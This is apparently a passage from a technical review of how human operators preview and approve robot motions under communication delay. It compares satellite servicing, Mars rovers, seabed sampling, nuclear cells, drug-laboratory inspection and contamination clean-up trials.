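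Pryor and colleagues call the workload result significant, though it misses the usual 5% threshold. The study gives moderate evidence that a well-designed headset interface is less tiring, but no evidence that it helps operators catch more bad plans. The team had also redesigned the tool holder, so we can't attribute the absence of failures to IPSE.

The scene model was 3 to 5 millimetres out of line with the real satellite, more than the 2.13-millimetre difference between the tool and the pipe in the earlier study. A nozzle could be centred in the preview and still hit the rim, so the operators had to check the alignment in the camera picture before inserting the tool. For this task, the only sensible arrangement is for operators to approve the long reach from the preview and the last few centimetres from the camera picture.

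### Cutting insulation

Cutting is harder to preview than reaching because the material moves and the cut is permanent. The Johns Hopkins team asked five trained robot operators to cut two sides of a soft insulation cover with a rotating blade, again with a five-second delay. With the keyboard, an operator could type a position, see it as a ring on the picture, and press "move". With the surgical console, the blade followed the operator's hand.

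| Interface | Share of the path cut completely | Average time | Difficulty (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard with camera pictures | 95.3% | 44 min | 3.2 |
| Keyboard with video projected on the 3D model | 99.7% | 35 min | 2.4 |
| Surgical console with the same 3D view | 91.2% | 18 min | 4.0 |

Hand control took half as long as the better keyboard method but left more of the insulation uncut. Kazanzides and colleagues attribute the speed to operators being unable to preview commands, and don't count it as an improvement. The extra 17 minutes seem well worth it on a satellite that nobody can visit. However, everyone used the interfaces in the same order, and the better keyboard method also had commands aligned with the cutting path, so its better results can't be attributed entirely to the 3D view.

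At two millimetres a second, a blade travels another centimetre during a five-second round trip, so the robot has to detect a bad cut itself. For a fixed blade sliding along tape, the team predicted the force along the cut as

$$\hat F_t = \mu F_n + F_c,$$

where $F_n$ is the force pressing the blade down, $\mu = 0.56$ is the measured friction coefficient and $F_c$, about 4 newtons, is the force needed to cut the tape. Pressing with 10 newtons should therefore produce about 9.6 newtons along the cut. A reading more than 30% away from the prediction, below 6.7 or above 12.5 newtons, often meant that something was wrong, such as tape bunching up in front of the blade. The operator approves the path, and this check decides whether the robot may continue along it.

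### Commands from the space station

Astronauts orbiting the Moon or Mars could control robots on the surface with much less delay than people on Earth. Mellinkoff and Bailey (2017) measured how delay affects exploration with a rover in *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations*. Exploring a moonlike landscape took 150% longer when they raised the delay from at most 0.4 seconds to 2.6 seconds, roughly the delay between Earth and the far side of the Moon.

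The International Space Station has stood in for such an orbiting base. In the Kontur-2 experiments, astronauts steered robots on the ground with a joystick that let them feel contact forces, and the delay was only 20 to 30 milliseconds. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) lists Kontur-2 alongside METERON, a European programme in which crews also commanded rovers and robots with arms.

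Justin, a wheeled humanoid built by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), took part in METERON in 2017 and 2018. Astronauts used a tablet to choose an object and a task, such as inspecting a solar panel at a mock Martian site in Germany, and the robot planned the motions. According to *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), two related METERON experiments, SUPVIS-E and SUPVIS-M, also used task-level commands from a graphical interface.

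An astronaut who chooses a task on a tablet authorises far more than one who approves a single reach. The astronaut decides whether a panel needs inspecting and whether this is a good time, and leaves the arm's path to the robot. That makes sense when the crew is busy and the robot has space around it. Beside a leaking canister, it would omit the most important check, a human review of the arm's path.

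NASA tried a different kind of preview with K10, a rover at its Ames research centre in California. In 2013, three astronauts on the space station commanded the rover for a total of 11 hours, mostly by sending sequences of tasks and watching their progress (Burns, Mellinkoff and colleagues, 2017, *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics*). One job was to roll out strips of plastic film as the arms of a simulated radio telescope. Luca Parmitano, one of the astronauts, first ran each sequence with the film dispenser off to confirm that the rover could do it, then ran it again with the dispenser on.

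A rehearsal with the real robot tests its wheels on the actual ground, so it can reveal a blocked route even if the scene model is wrong. However, the rover has to drive the whole route twice, and the rehearsal must be harmless. A rover can safely practise driving past a rock without unrolling any film, but it would be dangerous for a robot to practise reaching towards an unstable bomb.

### Rover commands for Mars

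A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a round trip takes 6 to 44 minutes. The Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Telepresence Final Report* classes the Mars rovers from Sojourner to Curiosity as high-latency telerobotics. Their operators can't watch a drive in real time and stop it, so they write a sequence of commands in advance, often for a whole Martian day. They simulate the sequence on a terrain model built from the rover's pictures and correct it before transmitting it.

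The simulation serves as the preview, but each approval covers far more motion than in the other settings. If a day's work consists of 20 motions and a radio signal takes 20 minutes to make the round trip, waiting for a result and a new approval after each motion would add almost seven hours, even with a permanent radio link. A day-long sequence avoids that wait, but its later commands depend on guesses about where the earlier ones will leave the rover.

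Wheel slip can make those guesses wrong. If a rover commanded to drive 30 metres slips by 10%, it stops three metres short, and an arm motion planned for a rock at the end of the drive would miss the rock. No operator can intervene during the sequence, so planners may end it after the drive or program the rover to measure its progress and stop if the slip exceeds a limit.

Soft ground is another danger. In 2009 the rover Spirit broke through a surface crust into soft sand and never got out. Pictures of the surface could not reliably show how firm the ground underneath was, so a convincing simulation could have shown the wheels rolling safely over it. People on Earth do have hours to examine a plan and can involve several specialists, unlike an operator who has to answer a prompt in 15 seconds.

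### Sampling the seabed

Scientists usually collect deep-sea samples with remotely operated vehicles connected to a ship by cable. A pilot on the ship steers the vehicle's arm, often one joint at a time, using several live camera feeds. Controlling the arm from shore, or without a cable, saves space on the ship but leaves much less bandwidth for video.

The SHared Autonomy for Remote Collaboration system (SHARC) was built for these conditions. Phung, Billings and colleagues explain in *A Shared Autonomy System for Precise and Efficient Remote Underwater Manipulation* that slow picture updates can matter more than the signal's travel time. Sound takes about eight seconds to travel to a vehicle 6,000 metres down and back, but if the link carries only one picture every ten seconds, the operator's view can be ten seconds old even without counting travel time. In those ten seconds, a vehicle drifting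 at one centimetre a second would shift the arm ten centimetres relative to the target.

SHARC combines a 3D reconstruction from a stereo camera with stored models of the arm, the vehicle and its tools. The tools carry printed markers, so the software can locate them even when murky water spoils the reconstruction of the seabed. The operator sets a target with hand gestures or gives a spoken command such as "pick up the push core on the left" (a push core is a tube for collecting sediment). The screen or headset shows the planned arm motion before the arm carries it out. Several people can watch and prepare plans, but only the "science operator" is authorized to start them.

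*Enhancing scientific exploration of the deep sea through shared autonomy*, by Phung, Billings and colleagues, describes a field trial in the San Pedro Basin off California in September 2021. The team operated the vehicle Nereid Under Ice at depths of more than 1,000 metres, with scientists in Chicago, Boston and Woods Hole and a crew on the ship. They took a push core from a microbial mat and held a delicate X-ray sensor against the seabed, positioning it to within centimetres. The sensor detected raised levels of iron in the mat.

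The trial shows that people on shore can do useful contact work this way. It was a single demonstration without success rates or a comparison, so it doesn't show how often the method fails. During the trial, users forgot which button did what and had trouble aligning tools when picking them up and putting them back, so the team replaced the hand controllers with gestures and automated tool handling.

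### SHARC in the laboratory

The developers then compared the revised headset interface with a conventional controller. Six professional pilots and 17 novices took part, though not everyone used both methods. They put a wooden block in a basket and punched a paper target with a push core. The picture rate varied from ten a second to one every ten seconds.

Because failed attempts also cost time, Phung and colleagues divided the average completion time by the success rate:

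$$E[T] = \frac{\bar T}{R}.$$

If an attempt takes 200 seconds and half the attempts succeed, the expected time to succeed is 400 seconds. With one picture every ten seconds, pilots' expected time was twice as long with the conventional controller as with SHARC, and novices' was 7.6 times as long. Success rates with SHARC were 57% higher for pilots and 278% higher for novices. Nine of the 14 people who used the conventional controller crashed the arm at least once, compared with one of the 14 who used SHARC.

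SHARC's advantage disappeared over a good link, with no significant difference in expected time at ten pictures a second. In the final block trial, pilots' expected time was 73 seconds with the conventional controller and 107 seconds with SHARC, while novices' expected times were 129 and 119 seconds. A trained pilot with live video may therefore have little reason to switch to SHARC.

Most people who used the conventional controller at low picture rates resorted to move-and-wait, and their large motions caused most of the crashes. This supports the use of machine-planned motions, but SHARC's automatic tool handling also helped a great deal. Ten of the 14 people failed at least once while picking up or returning the push core with the conventional controller, and nobody did with SHARC. One SHARC user accidentally started a tool pickup when trying to put the tool back, which caused only a delay.

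The trials took place in air, with no current, no mud and a fixed arm. An evaluator also watched the planned motions and the real arm and could stop a trial, so the participants were not the only safeguard. The formula for expected time also assumes that people can try again, but a push core dropped on the seabed may be lost for good.

### Nuclear sites

Planned motions can be easier to preview in a sealed cell for radioactive material, because engineers usually know where its walls, benches and tools are, the robot can have a fixed base, and a cable can provide a fast link. Previewing is harder during decommissioning, because the cell's contents may have shifted or corroded since anyone last recorded them.

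Fast links also make direct control attractive. *Game changing telexistence technologies showcased at the BattleLab* (2023), published by the British government, describes a system for nuclear decommissioning from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the company SenseGlove and the University of Twente. The operator wears gloves that track the fingers and moves one pair of robot arms. A remote pair, strong enough to lift heavy loads, copies the movement. Cameras and microphones give the operator a sense of depth and of the surroundings. The system is a modern version of Goertz's coupled arms, so the operator has no finished motion to approve. The April 2023 account covers a demonstration and doesn't show that the system has entered service.

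Operators of arms like these could still use a preview for some of the work. An operator could approve a planned path for carrying a drum across the cell, where an elbow might hit a pipe, and then use the gloves to free the drum's lid. Direct control suits the lid better because nobody knows in advance how firmly it will be stuck. SHARC's developers have also proposed using their method for nuclear decommissioning, though a sea trial provides little evidence of how it would perform there.

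Radiation gradually destroys cameras and other electronics, so every pause for approval uses up some of their working life. Suppose a camera can absorb 1,000 grays, the unit of radiation dose, and sits in a field of 50 grays an hour, so that it lasts 20 hours. If the operator spends 15 seconds checking each of 200 motions, the checks take 50 minutes, or about 4% of the camera's life. That is a small loss compared with dropping a drum. At ten minutes per decision, the checks would take about 33 hours and the camera would fail before they were finished, so plans that need long discussion are better examined from a stored scan, with the camera withdrawn.

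As in bomb disposal, each lift, cut or opening needs its own approval. A cut can release dust, which can't be undone, and a scan of a drum's outside doesn't show whether liquid has collected inside.

### Drug laboratories

Police entering an illegal drug laboratory may meet toxic or explosive chemicals and sometimes suspects. Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues (2024), in *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders*, built a system for the first inspection with TNO and the Dutch police. It uses the four-legged robot Spot and has four levels of autonomy:

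- the software chooses where to go and plans the route;
- the operator chooses the destination and the software plans the route;
- the operator selects a single action, such as opening a door;
- the operator steers the robot directly.

At the highest level, the software picks the job $\tau$ with the largest difference between reward and cost:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau\,[R(\tau)-C(\tau)].$$

The tested version rewarded the robot for exploring new areas. An unexplored room worth 10 points, with a penalty of 4 for reaching it, ranks above one worth 8 with a penalty of 3, because it scores 6 rather than 5. Unless the designer also adds a penalty for danger, a door with fumes behind it scores the same as a harmless one.

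When the robot detects a person or a container, it prompts the operator to take over. The operator then wears a headset, moves the arm with a hand controller and drives with a foot pedal. The screen displays the robot's plans, but Meijer and colleagues do not describe a step in which the operator approves a plan before the robot moves. This version also could not have previewed a grasp on most of the objects it recognised, because its object detector located them only in the camera image, not in the room.

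Four police officers tried the system in a mock laboratory of about 15 by 20 metres. The robot searched by itself for three hazards, and the officers used remote control to put a bottle representing a toxic chemical into a waste box. They liked being able to take over, and used automatic navigation to save effort and to bring the robot back into radio range. But they would rather have started with remote control and added autonomy than the other way round. The door between the rooms was already open, and the control station was in the same room as the robot, so the trial didn't test automatic door opening or the isolation of a distant operator.

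Approval would help most before the robot opens a door, because opening it can release vapour or expose the robot to a suspect, and closing it again does not reverse either. Driving down a clear corridor needs much less scrutiny. An operator could approve a stretch of exploration that ends at any closed door, then look at the live picture before deciding whether to open it.

### Dstl's contamination trial

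Dstl has reported a trial in an empty shopping unit, where robots had to find, sample and clean up simulated contamination. Poor light, obstacles and hard-to-reach surfaces made the work difficult, and indoor air currents can push drones off course.

Createc supplied control software for a drone, a robot dog and four-wheeled vehicles that collected information and samples. These machines worked autonomously, but an operator could switch them to remote control. Dstl says they can climb stairs, open car doors and use tools. A company called Autonomous Devices brought a drone that takes swabs and sprays decontaminant, and the University of Bristol is developing a ground vehicle with an arm that sprays alongside a tethered drone. Dstl does not say who controlled the swabbing and spraying, mentions no approval of planned motions, and gives no success rates.

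Dstl reports that Merlin, its prototype robot that looks for chemical agents, worked continuously for several hours while staff monitored it from a safe distance. This doesn't necessarily mean that the robot waited for their approval.

For spraying, an operator would need a preview of the covered surface more than one of the arm. If each pass covers a strip 20 centimetres wide and the passes are 15 centimetres apart, neighbouring strips overlap by five centimetres. If one pass then strays three centimetres to the left and the next three to the right, they leave a one-centimetre gap of contaminated wall. An animation of the arm's motion would show nothing wrong, because the arm has hit nothing. A useful preview would colour the parts of the wall that remain covered after allowing for positioning errors. A swab afterwards would test whether the cleaning worked.

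### The settings compared

The approved steps in this table come from the systems described above, except in the nuclear row, which gives the step size recommended here for a planned motion.

| Setting | Delay | Scene knowledge | Reversibility | Approved step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite servicing | Several seconds; five in most tests | Good for the satellite's rigid parts, poor for soft insulation and anything left out of the model | A reach is usually reversible; a cut or a lost tool isn't | A chain of waypoints, or the first part of one |
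| Surface robot commanded from orbit | From 20 milliseconds to about 0.4 seconds | Maps and known equipment | Driving usually is; deploying equipment may not be | A task or a sequence of tasks |
| Mars rover | 6 to 44 minutes, plus waits for a radio link | Detailed pictures of the surface, little about the ground below | Often reversible, but nobody can rescue a stuck rover | Often a day's sequence |
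| Seabed sampling | Up to about 8 seconds by sound at 6,000 metres, plus up to 10 seconds between pictures | Good for marked tools, variable for the seabed | A disturbed sample or dropped tool may be lost | One arm motion or tool pickup |
| Nuclear cell | Short over a cable | Good for fixed structures, poor for old or damaged contents | Spills and released dust are very hard to undo | One carry, lift or cut |
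| Drug laboratory or contaminated building | Usually short, with possible dropouts | Little at the start, growing as the robot explores | Driving usually is; opening a door or spilling a chemical isn't | A destination or an action, with no separate approval of the motion described |
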